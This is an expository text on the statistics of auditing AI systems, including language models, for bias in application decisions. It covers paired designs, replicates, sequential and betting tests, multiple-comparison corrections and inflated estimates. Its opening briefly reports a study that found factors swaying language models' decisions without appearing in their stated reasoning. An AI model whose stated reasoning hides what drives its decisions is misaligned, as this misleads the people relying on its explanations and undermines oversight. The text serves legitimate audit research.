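An auditor needs a pilot study to estimate the discordance rate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to look for factors that influence language models' decisions on job, loan and university applications without appearing in the models' stated reasoning. Between 5% and 20% of the pairs were discordant. At a discordance rate of 20%, the paper calculates that 1,600 pairs are enough to detect a disparity as small as 3.1 percentage points in a single test. The smallest detectable disparity rises to 4.6 points at a significance level of 0.1%, roughly the level the study needed because it tested many factors at once.

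Their confidence intervals show how much precision an auditor loses by ignoring the pairing. All 52 effects they report passed McNemar's test at a strict significance level, but only 35 of the 95% intervals exclude zero. They calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for independent groups. For one effect of 6.0 points, based on 1,490 pairs, this method gives an interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points. The P value for that effect implies a discordance rate of about 10%, so an interval that accounts for the pairing would run from about 4.4 to 7.6 points, about half as wide.

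### What 1,000 prompts can detect

The next table compares designs that all spend 1,000 prompts, at a base rate of 50% and with 80% power.

| Design | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 500 résumés for each group, all different | 8.9 points |
| 500 pairs, 20% discordant | 5.6 points |
| 500 pairs, 10% discordant | 4.0 points |
| 500 pairs, 5% discordant | 2.8 points |

At a discordance rate of 5%, the last design would produce about 25 flips, and at least 18 of them would have to be in the same direction for the result to be significant.

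The discordance rate can be high without bias, because many AI systems give varying answers to the same prompt. An auditor can measure this background rate with replicates, which are identical prompts submitted again. If 8% of identical pairs and 10% of matched pairs get different answers, most of the disagreements in the matched pairs are probably noise. Noise is as likely to favour one group as the other, so it doesn't bias the estimated disparity, but it increases the number of pairs required.

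### Clear-cut and borderline cases

Choosing cases with a low discordance rate, as the table seems to suggest, does not necessarily make an audit better at detecting bias. The easiest way to lower the rate is to add résumés so strong or so weak that changing the name could not affect the outcome. Suppose 500 borderline pairs have a discordance rate of 20%, so that the audit can detect a disparity of 5.6 points. If the auditor adds 500 pairs that never flip, the discordance rate falls to 10% and the minimum detectable effect to 2.8 points. The true disparity, averaged over all 1,000 pairs, also falls by half, so the auditor has used twice as many prompts for the same chance of detecting the bias.

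It is hard to tell in advance which cases are borderline for a particular system. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote fictitious applications and labelled them as clear acceptances, borderline or clear rejections. One language model advanced 99.3%, 50.7% and 0.2% of the job applicants in these categories, almost exactly as intended. But it approved 93.8% of the borderline loan applications, which left little room for a name to raise the approval rate. Another model approved 56.0% of them. The usual remedy is to run a pilot and keep the cases that the system selects about half the time.

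An audit restricted to borderline cases overstates the disparity among all applicants. If a quarter of real applicants are borderline, with a disparity of 8 points among them and none among the rest, the overall disparity is 2 points. The auditor therefore needs to estimate how common borderline applicants are before making any claim about all applicants.

### Scores and decisions

Numerical scores can reveal a change that is too small to alter a decision. In the earlier example, a system deducts a tenth of a standard deviation from the score of every applicant in one group. The table gives the total number of prompts needed to detect this deduction with 80% power if half of the other group passes the cut-off. The figures for the paired designs are based on a correlation of 0.9 between the two scores in a pair.

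| Design | Decisions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | about 4,900 | about 3,100 |
| Matched pairs | about 1,400 | about 310 |

Pairing helps scores more than it helps decisions. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 times the variance of a single score. For unrelated applicants it is twice the variance of a single score, so pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by a factor of ten. The advantage of scores over decisions grows as the cut-off becomes more selective. If the cut-off passes only 2% of one group, an unpaired audit of decisions needs about 28,800 trials, while the numbers needed for scores stay the same.

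An auditor cannot tell from a difference in average scores how many decisions would change, because that depends on how many applicants score close to the cut-off. A language model's score may also play no part in its decision, particularly if the prompt asks for both. In four of the configurations that Morla and colleagues tested, average scores differed between groups by a small but statistically significant 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The lowest impact ratios for decisions in those configurations ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, and only one was below the four-fifths threshold.

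*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* treats audits of scores as proxies for audits of decisions. It also uses logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities. In a comparison of selection rates on US census data, an audit using logits needed an average of 708 queries to find a violation, compared with 2,157 using probabilities and 2,349 using decisions alone. But for true positive rates on the same data, the audit of decisions usually found that the models were within the tolerance, while the audit of logits often reached no conclusion. A tolerance of 5 percentage points has no unique equivalent in logits, so the auditor has to set a separate tolerance for logits.

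An auditor who has collected scores and knows the real cut-off can also apply that cut-off to the scores and count the decisions that would change. This takes no further prompts, and it lets the auditor report how many applicants the name affects separately from whether it affects the system.

### Why repeated prompts are worth less than new ones

Suppose an auditor has 20 résumés, assigns 10 to each group without pairing them, and submits each one 50 times. The audit has 1,000 trials, but each résumé's outcomes will depend mostly on how strong it is. If one group happens to receive the stronger résumés, more repeats will not correct the imbalance.

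The within-résumé correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes for the same résumé are. It is 0 if repeats of one résumé resemble each other no more than trials of different résumés do, and 1 if every repeat gives the same answer. The average of m repeats has a variance of

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of a single trial. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. With 50 repeats and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 trials are therefore worth about 1,000/15.7, or 64, independent ones.

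Most of those repeats add little information. With 10 repeats of each résumé, the audit would use 200 prompts and be worth 54 independent trials. With unlimited repeats it would be worth 67, because the total cannot exceed the number of résumés divided by the correlation. Submitting 1,000 different résumés once each would take the same number of prompts as the audit did and provide 1,000 independent trials.

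At a base rate of 50%, the audit of 20 résumés has a minimum detectable effect of about 35 points, compared with 8.9 points for 1,000 independent trials. If the auditor treats the trials as independent, the standard error will be too small by a factor of four, and the auditor will find a statistically significant disparity about 62% of the time when there is none.

A correlation of 0.3 may be too low. Across the configurations that Morla and colleagues report, differences between applicants' profiles accounted for 77% to 100% of the variance in scores, partly because the researchers deliberately chose strong, borderline and weak profiles. With a correlation of 0.77, the 1,000 trials would be worth 26 independent ones.

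### Replicates in a paired audit

Pairing keeps differences in résumé quality from affecting the comparison, since each résumé appears under both names. But the effect of the name can still vary between résumés. A system might penalise a Black-sounding name heavily on an application for a sales job and not at all on one for a nursing job, so the average effect depends on which résumés the auditor chose.

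Suppose there are S profiles (résumés or other cases), and the auditor submits each version of each profile m times. Let τ² be the variance of the name's true effect across profiles, and σ² the variance between repeated calls with an identical prompt. For one profile:

1. The average score for each version has a variance of σ²/m from call to call.
2. The contrast, or difference between the two averages, has a call-to-call variance of 2σ²/m. The profile's overall quality appears in both averages and cancels out.
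3. The true effect for this profile differs from the average effect over all profiles, which adds τ².

Averaging the contrast over S independently chosen profiles divides the total by S:

variance of the mean contrast = τ²/S + 2σ²/(S·m)

More replicates shrink only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below τ²/S without more profiles. The table shows the effect for scores out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5 points between calls (σ) and 3 points between profiles (τ).

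| Profiles | Replicates of each version | Total prompts | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 5 | 200 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 25 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 points |

For a fixed number of prompts, the most precise design uses each profile only once. The second term depends only on the total number of prompts, while the first falls with every new profile. Replicates make sense when good profiles are expensive to produce. If a new profile costs C times as much as one call, the best number of replicates per profile is (σ/τ) × √C. With the values in the table and C = 36, the best number is 10.

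With at least two replicates, an auditor can also measure how noisy the system is. Setting a language model's temperature (a parameter that controls randomness) to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Morla and colleagues sent the same request to a model three times at temperature zero and got two different decisions, which they attribute to how the hardware groups requests and rounds numbers.

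They recommend 36 profiles with three replicates over 50 profiles with two, partly because a third replicate gives a better estimate of the noise. The two designs need about the same number of calls, and in their simulations both have 97% power to detect a difference of half the call-to-call standard deviation. But those simulations assume that a name has the same effect on every profile, so τ is zero and there is no floor. According to the variance formula, the 50-profile design is more precise when τ exceeds about 0.44σ.

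An auditor can analyse the results correctly without knowing τ or σ. The auditor averages the replicates, calculates one contrast per profile and estimates the standard error from the spread of the contrasts, which reflects both sources of variation. With yes-or-no decisions, McNemar's test also needs one pair per profile. Entering 50 replicates of the same pair as 50 pairs would repeat the error of the unpaired audit. The only exception is an audit concerned solely with these particular profiles. The floor then disappears, but the auditor has no basis for applying the result to other applicants.

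### Names and prompt templates as samples

The same reasoning applies to anything else the auditor chooses from a larger set, such as names. A name signals more than race or gender, so a system may respond to it for reasons unrelated to the group. If the average scores for names within a group have a variance of ν², and the auditor uses K names per group, the names add 2ν²/K to the variance of the contrast. With a standard deviation of 1 point between names and four names per group, the audit cannot reliably detect a difference of less than 2.0 points, however many calls it makes. With 50 names per group, this limit falls to about 0.6 points.

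Prompt templates, the instructions that surround the case, add a similar term. If the disparity varies between templates with variance κ², using T templates adds κ²/T. An audit with a single template can't estimate κ², so its result applies only to that wording.

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, collected 48,000 scores from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by combining 10 résumés with 32 names and three prompts and repeating each combination 50 times. The comparison between racial groups therefore rests on eight names per group and 10 résumés. The statistical model treats the names as a random sample, so its standard errors allow for variation between names. They do not allow for variation between résumés, because each occupation had only one résumé and the statistical model includes occupation as a fixed factor. The results therefore do not show how much the racial gap would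 change with other résumés.

Armstrong and colleagues chose 50 repeats because the variance of the scores in a pilot settled after about 40. This is a reasonable way to measure the noise between calls, but it doesn't show whether eight names or 10 résumés are enough. The racial differences, of about 1 point out of 100, were significant when the prompt asked for an overall rating, but not when it asked how likely the model was to interview or hire the applicant.

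An auditor can avoid most of these problems with little extra work by randomly drawing a new pair of names and a new template for each profile, from the longest lists available. The variation between names and templates then becomes part of the variation between pairs, and adding pairs reduces the error from all of it.

### Looking at the results before the audit ends

The calculations above fix the number of trials in advance, but an auditor may prefer to check the results along the way and stop once they are clear, which saves prompts if the disparity is large. With an ordinary test, this raises the rate of false alarms because each look is another chance for one to occur. If there is no disparity and the auditor tests at the 5% level at equally spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues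 point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that an auditor who checks after every trial and sets no limit on the number of trials is certain to find a significant result eventually, even if there is no disparity.

Spending rules, which come from medical trials, divide the 5% among the planned looks. The O'Brien–Fleming rule uses very little of it at the start and keeps most of it for the end. With four equally spaced looks, the auditor stops if the P value is below 0.00005 at the first, 0.004 at the second, 0.019 at the third or 0.043 at the last. The total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%, and the final cut-off is only slightly stricter than in an audit with no early looks.

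Arcuschin and colleagues combined a rule of this kind with futility stopping, which abandons a comparison that is unlikely to become significant. They began with about 200 pairs for each factor and doubled the sample at each stage. After at least 25 discordant pairs, they dropped any factor with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. They estimate that early stopping cut the number of pairs by about 40% and the total cost from about $7,500 to $5,000.

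Their cut-offs are slightly too lenient. They correspond to a critical value of 1.96/√t, where t is the share of the available cases used so far and 1.96 is the critical value for a single test at the 5% level. With four equally spaced looks, the numerator would have to be 2.02 to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Using 1.96 raises it to about 6%.

A spending rule needs a planned maximum number of trials. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that does not. It imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on which group the system will favour. In each round the auditor obtains one decision for each group, Y₁ and Y₂, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and multiplies the gambler's wealth by

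1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₂)

The stake, λ, can change from round to round, but the auditor must set it before seeing that round's decisions. If both groups have the same selection rate, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every trial, stop at any time and report a disparity if the wealth has reached 20.

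When applied to matched pairs, the test depends only on discordant pairs, like McNemar's test, because the multiplier is 1 whenever the two decisions agree. With a stake of 0.5, each flip in the expected direction multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each flip in the other direction halves it. It takes eight flips in a row in the expected direction for the wealth to pass 20, whereas the exact version of McNemar's test needs at least six flips to reach significance.

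The number of pairs this method needs still grows with the inverse square of the disparity. A gambler who knew the best stake from the start would need about 6ψ/δ² pairs on average, close to the 6.2ψ/δ² needed for a one-sided McNemar's test planned for exactly the right disparity. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the best stake from earlier results, which takes more pairs. The advantage is that the auditor can start without knowing how large the disparity is. The guarantee also holds if the system changes during the audit, as long as the groups' selection rates stay equal, so the test is suitable for monitoring a system in use.

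Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with two ways of repeating an ordinary test on successive batches of data. Testing every batch at the same significance level produced far too many false alarms. Halving the level with each batch controlled false alarms when the data came from a stable source, but took longer to find real disparities. The betting test usually found disparities fastest for a given rate of false alarms. Chugg and colleagues did not compare it with other sequential methods, such as spending rules.

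The reported reduction in queries from stopping early depends heavily on the fixed audit used for comparison. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* compares a sequential test with a fixed audit of 4,000 queries, using a tolerance of 5 points. For two models with a disparity of about 17 points, the sequential test needed only 191 and 215 queries on average and was right in all 20 runs for each. But a fixed audit planned for a disparity that large would have needed at most about 530 queries, split equally between two groups, so much of the apparent reduction comes from using a larger fixed audit than necessary. For two models with a disparity of about 9 points, the sequential test averaged about 2,400 queries and found the violation in 70% to 75% of runs, compared with 95% to 100% for the fixed audit. The sequential test has the most difficulty when the disparity is close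 to the tolerance. When the disparity in true positive rates was about 8 points, 70% to 80% of runs ended without a conclusion. The stopping thresholds also provide no exact guarantee about error rates.

### Choosing which cases to submit

An auditor can also save queries by using the results so far to choose the next case. This mainly helps when the system's owner limits queries or a person has to check every output, since the calls themselves can be cheap. Morla and colleagues paid about $2.20 for 1,080 calls to a small commercial model. At that price, the 15,700 prompts needed to detect a 1-point disparity at a discordance rate of 10% would cost about $32.

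If an auditor keeps submitting variations of résumés for which the decision has already flipped against one group, the disparity in the sample will be larger than among applicants in general. Zhou and colleagues argue that cases chosen freely during an audit cannot be used to estimate average performance. Their method instead tests whether a system performs below a stated standard for any sufficiently large subgroup, using a betting argument to control false alarms. It can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Failing to find such a subgroup is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor's search strategy would eventually have found one if it existed.

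*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates an overall disparity by choosing which cases to query. Its algorithm trains two small language models to imitate the answers the audited system has given so far, one with the largest disparity consistent with those answers and the other with the smallest. It then submits the cases on which the two models disagree most to the audited system, retrains both models on the new answers, and repeats until the two disparities are close.

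They measured how many queries were needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below a target, and compared the results with those from stratified sampling, which draws cases at random from each group.

| Audited system | Target error | Selective queries | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier with an artificial bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier with an artificial bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
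| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, comes from a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased and whose design resembled that of the imitations. For the commercial model, the saving was a factor of five at the strict target and 1.4 at the looser one, and selective queries were less accurate than random ones for roughly the first 100 queries. The factor of 41 is uncertain because the 95% interval for the figure of 5,956 runs from 1,268 to 7,652.

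The method also requires a pool of cases, about 50,000 in each experiment, for which the auditor already knows the correct answer and the person's group. It estimates a difference between groups in ranking accuracy, meaning how well the system ranks correct cases above incorrect ones within each group. Hartmann and colleagues did not test it on selection rates. An auditor could not use the query counts in the table to decide when to stop, because they depend on knowing the true disparity. The auditor would instead have to rely on the gap between the two imitations, which Hartmann and colleagues caution is only a rough guide when the imitations differ in design from the audited system.

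## Many groups, many tests and exaggerated estimates

Auditors usually compare more than two groups, which leaves fewer trials for each. Three racial groups crossed with two genders make six groups, so an auditor with 1,000 independent trials has about 167 for each. At a base rate of 50%, the minimum detectable effect for one pair of groups is then 15.3 percentage points, compared with 8.9 when there are two groups. Six groups also form 15 pairs, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Correcting for all 15 tests raises the minimum detectable effect to about 21 points.

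### Correcting for many comparisons

If all six groups have the same long-run selection rate and the auditor tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is about 37%. This is lower than the 54% for 15 independent tests because pairs that share a group tend to give similar results.

The simplest way to keep the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 15 tests, the level becomes 0.33% and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.94. The table shows how much this reduces power with 167 trials per group.

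| Number of tests | Significance level for each | Trials needed, relative to one test | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 15.3 points |
| 5 | 1% | 1.5 times | 18.7 points |
| 15 | 0.33% | 1.8 times | 20.7 points |
| 50 | 0.1% | 2.2 times | 22.6 points |

Tukey's method, which allows for the overlap between pairs, does slightly better for 15 tests, at 20.2 points.

Dividing the trials among more groups usually increases the required sample size by a larger factor than correcting for multiple tests does. To keep the minimum detectable effect at 8.9 points, an auditor with six groups needs 3,000 trials instead of 1,000 before the correction and about 5,450 after it.

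A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported disparities that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out for audits. The auditor sorts the P values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times the chosen rate. The auditor then finds the last P value that is within its limit and reports that comparison and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented example with 15 tests and a rate of 5%:

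| Rank | P value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0167 |
| 6 to 15 | all above 0.08 | 0.0200 to 0.0500 |

The procedure reports the first four comparisons. The third has a p-value above its own limit but is still reported because the fourth is within its limit. The Bonferroni correction would report only the first, and uncorrected tests would report five.

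The loss of power depends on how many disparities are real. If eight of 15 comparisons are significant, the p-value cut-off for all 15 is 0.027 and the minimum detectable effect is about 17 points. If there are no real disparities, every reported disparity is false, and the procedure is about as strict as the Bonferroni correction.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) prove in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with their test if the groups do not overlap and the auditor already knows the reference value. The proof does not cover comparisons between pairs of groups, because these overlap. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid for any kind of dependence, but with 15 tests its significance thresholds are 3.3 times stricter. The auditor also has to decide which tests count as one family. In AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues count three, four or six significant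 results depending on the procedure and the family.

How strictly an audit should correct for multiple tests depends on how its results will be used. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between flagging groups that a model treats badly and certifying groups that it treats adequately. They consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate, so they control only the false discovery rate when flagging. Using data on 6,781 people assessed by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, they tested 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, controlling the false discovery rate at 10%. For certificates, they use bounds that hold for all groups at once. A single margin would have to be wide enough for the smallest group, so they use wider margins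 for smaller groups and narrower ones for larger groups.

Tang and colleagues simulated the trade-off with 1,000 observations spread over 26 groups, or about 38 in each. Half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation. A strict method found 19% of these groups, and on average 4% of its flags were false. A more sensitive method found 58% of them, but on average 16% of its flags were false. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the sensitive method wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of simulated audits, compared with 5% for the strict method.

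The sensitive method detects more excesses because it allows more false alarms, but an ordinary test with the same false-alarm rate would detect more. For a single group exactly at the tolerance, Tang and colleagues' formula gives the sensitive method a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. With 38 observations, an ordinary one-sided test at that rate would detect an excess of a quarter of a standard deviation about 66% of the time, compared with 58% for the sensitive method under the formula.

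### Why the gap between the highest and lowest group is misleading

Audits of many groups often report the gap between the highest and lowest group results. Even when there is no true disparity, this gap tends to grow with the number of groups, because an extra group can widen the range but never narrow it.

In an early draft of their study, Morla and colleagues divided the range of scores across six versions of a profile by the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for a substantial disparity. They later proved that with six groups, the ratio is about 2.25 even when group has no effect.

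To see why, suppose that k scores are independent draws from the same distribution, and let F(x) be the probability that a score is at or below x. A point x lies inside the range unless all the scores are above it or all are at or below it, so the probability that it lies inside is 1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding this up over every x gives the expected range:

E[Rₖ] = ∫ [ 1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ ] dx

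For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, which is about 2.25 times as large. If repeated calls have a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, the scores from two identical prompts will differ by 5.6 points on average, and the scores for six groups will span 12.7 points on average even without any bias.

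The same is true of decisions. With a selection rate of p, the chance that k independent decisions do not all agree is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a rate of 10%, this is 18% for two decisions and 47% for six.

| Groups | Inflation for scores | Inflation for decisions, 50% selected | Inflation for decisions, 10% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
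| 6 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.00 | 3.62 |

Selection rates in an unpaired audit have the same problem. With 1,000 trials split evenly across six groups and a base rate of 50%, each group's observed rate has a standard error of 3.9 points. If all the long-run rates are equal, the expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is still 9.8 points. In about a third of such audits, the lowest group will have an impact ratio below 0.8.

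*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studied six common summaries of disparity across groups, including this gap. In simulations of 5,000 people divided equally among 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true disparities, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model's accuracy varies more by language than by age simply because there are more languages than age bands.

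### A matched comparison and a permutation test

An auditor can correct the range by comparing it with the range that noise would produce for the same number of groups. One way is to divide the observed ratio by the inflation factor, but this assumes normally distributed noise. Morla and colleagues prefer to use replicates. They measure how much the scores vary between identical calls, draw six values from that noise for each profile, and take the average range as the benchmark. They scale the noise to each profile because some profiles produce noisier scores than others. Pooling the noise without scaling would make the benchmark too high and could hide a disparity. The method fails when a system gives almost identical answers every time, because the benchmark is then close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

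A permutation test avoids this problem because it doesn't need a noise benchmark. Each profile has six scores, one for each group. If the group signal has no effect, any of the six scores could equally well have gone to any group. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate each group's average score over all profiles, and take the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
2. Shuffle the six group labels within each profile and calculate the gap again.
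3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Morla and colleagues use 10,000.
4. Count the shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the P value.

Shuffling group labels within each profile prevents differences in résumé strength from affecting the comparison. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and it produces one P value for all six groups, so the auditor does not have to correct for 15 pairwise comparisons. The statistic has to be the gap between group averages. If it were the average range within profiles, the P value would always be 1, because shuffling labels within a profile does not change that profile's highest or lowest score.

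A significant result means that the group labels matter, but it does not show which group the system disadvantages. Picking out the lowest of six groups afterwards is a further comparison, and the test does not control false alarms for it. The test can also disagree with the matched ratio, as it did in AgentFairBench, because the test is sensitive to a small shift that recurs across profiles, while the ratio is sensitive to a wide spread between groups, even if their order changes from profile to profile.

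Records of real applicants contain no matched profiles, so the auditor shuffles group membership across the whole dataset. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) uses such a test to search for subgroups in which a model performs badly. For a continuous variable such as age, testing every possible cutoff brings back the multiple comparisons problem. Debelak instead sorts people by age, adds up the model's errors in that order, and tests once whether the running total strays too far from what chance would produce. For unordered categories such as occupation, the method uses half the data to order the categories and the other half for the test.

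### Why significant results exaggerate

Low power causes audits to miss disparities and distorts their estimates of the ones they find. Suppose a system selects 50% of one group and 48% of another, and an auditor runs 500 trials for each. The standard error is 3.2 points, so only an estimate beyond 6.2 points in either direction is statistically significant. Every significant estimate is therefore at least three times the size of the true disparity.

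In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) name the two ways a significant result can mislead. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign, which in an audit means identifying the wrong group as disadvantaged. A Type M error is an error of magnitude, which they measure by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The table gives both for a true disparity of 2 points.

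| Total trials, split equally | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 6.2 points | 3.8 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 15% | 4.4 points | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 2.8 points | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 81% | 1.4 points | 1.1 | almost none |

As a rule of thumb, Gelman and Carlin say that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10%. One of their examples has almost the same standard error as the audit of 1,000 trials. A study of 2,972 people reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, 19% of significant results would have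 the wrong sign, and significant results would on average be eight times the size of the true difference.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the exaggeration worse because it raises the threshold for significance. With 167 trials per group and a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs, only estimates above 16 points are significant. If the true disparity is 5 points, every significant estimate is more than three times the true size.

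These calculations need an assumed true effect, which Gelman and Carlin say should come from evidence outside the study. This is a weakness, because a sceptic can make any significant result look unreliable by assuming a small enough effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) argues that the two concepts are useful for teaching but not for designing studies or interpreting results. Instead of Type S errors, it recommends testing against a minimum effect, which in an audit means a tolerance. For exaggeration, it recommends reporting either the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant, or an estimate adjusted for selection.

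The critical effect size is the better figure for most audit reports, because it depends only on the design. A reader who knows that nothing under 6.2 points could have been significant will treat an estimate of 7 points with caution. The adjusted estimate shows how much caution is needed. If the auditor reported the 7 points only because they were significant, the true disparity that best fits the result is about 2 points. Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin on type m and type s errors*, recommends the calculations to others but would not typically use them himself, because he does not want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all.

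### How audits come to contradict each other

Suppose 100 teams each run 1,000 trials on the system with the 2-point disparity. About nine will find a significant disparity in the right direction, and there is about a 38% chance that at least one will find one in the wrong direction. If only the significant results are published, the published disparities will average almost 8 points.

If there is no disparity, about five teams will still get a significant result. Their estimates will average 7.4 points in size, and each is equally likely to favour either group. A reader would see one audit report a large bias against Black applicants and another report a large bias against white applicants, although the system treats both alike. The same can happen within one study if the auditor tests many models, jobs and groups and reports only the most striking comparisons.

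Audits can also seem to disagree even when all of them are published. If the true disparity is 6.2 points, an audit of 1,000 trials has 50% power, so half the time one of two such audits will find a significant disparity and the other will not. Comparing the estimates is more reliable than comparing their significance. If one audit finds a disparity of 8 points and another finds 1 point, the first is significant and the second is not. But the 7-point difference has a standard error of 4.5 points, which gives a P value of 0.12, so the two results are compatible. Real audits also use different systems, names and prompts, so a conflict between them can be genuine.

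### Small groups and the case against strict correction

Strict correction protects a system's owner from false accusations but makes an audit more likely to miss real harm, especially to small groups, whose estimates are already the least precise. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that the number of groups grows quickly when an audit combines several attributes. Their European example combines ethnicity, nationality, gender and three other attributes, which produces 2,592 groups. An audit of a few thousand trials would have about one trial per group.

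Himmelreich and colleagues object to methods that relax the standard for small groups. One such method, by Kearns and colleagues, multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. Himmelreich and colleagues propose a principle of "minimal justice", under which the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others.

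An ordinary significance test applies the same standard to every group, but it treats the system as fair until the data show otherwise. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and a model is right about 11 of the 20 people in a group. The upper limit of the estimate is 73%, so the test cannot reject the claim that the model meets the standard. The model's owner might then prefer not to collect more data. Himmelreich and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which the model fails unless the lower limit for every group is above 70%. A model that is right about 16 of 20 people in a group would fail this test, because the lower limit is 65%. The reverse test needs no correction for the number of groups, since a bad model can pass only if its worst-served group passes its own test by chance. However, one very small group can block approval of a good model.

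An auditor can avoid most of the correction by naming a few comparisons in advance. With 1,000 trials over the six groups, comparing all the women with all the men uses 500 trials on each side, and comparing Black with white applicants uses 333. After a Bonferroni correction for two tests, the minimum detectable effects are 9.7 and 11.9 points, compared with 20.7 when testing all 15 pairs. But broad comparisons dilute a harm that affects only one group. If the system selects Black women at a rate 12 points below everyone else's, the disparity is 6 points by race and 4 by gender, and the audit will probably miss both.

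With constructed cases, an auditor can test all the pairs without correction, pick the most worrying one, and run a new audit of that pair alone. A second set of 1,000 trials has a minimum detectable effect of 8.9 points and needs no correction. Its estimate also avoids the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest gap, as long as the auditor reports it whatever the result and keeps it separate from the first set.

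Partial pooling keeps all the groups but adjusts their estimates. It assumes that the groups' long-run rates vary around a common average and uses the data to estimate how much they vary. Lum and colleagues show that the variance of the observed rates is, on average, the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance. The auditor can therefore estimate the true variance by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance. In the six-group audit, the sampling variance is 3.9², or about 15. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25, so the estimated true variance is about 10.

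Each estimate then moves towards the average. The share of its distance that it keeps is

true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

which here is 10/25, or 40%. If the average rate is 50%, a group with an observed rate of 42% gets an estimate of 46.8%. The largest gaps in a noisy audit are usually the most exaggerated, and pooling shrinks them without requiring a separate correction for each pair.

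The estimate of the true variance is uncertain, especially with only six groups. In this example, the data are also consistent with a variance of zero. Lum and colleagues warn against calculating an interval for the variance with a standard bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. In a simulation with 100 equal groups and no true differences, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true value, even after they subtracted the sampling variance once. When they subtracted the noise from both layers, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

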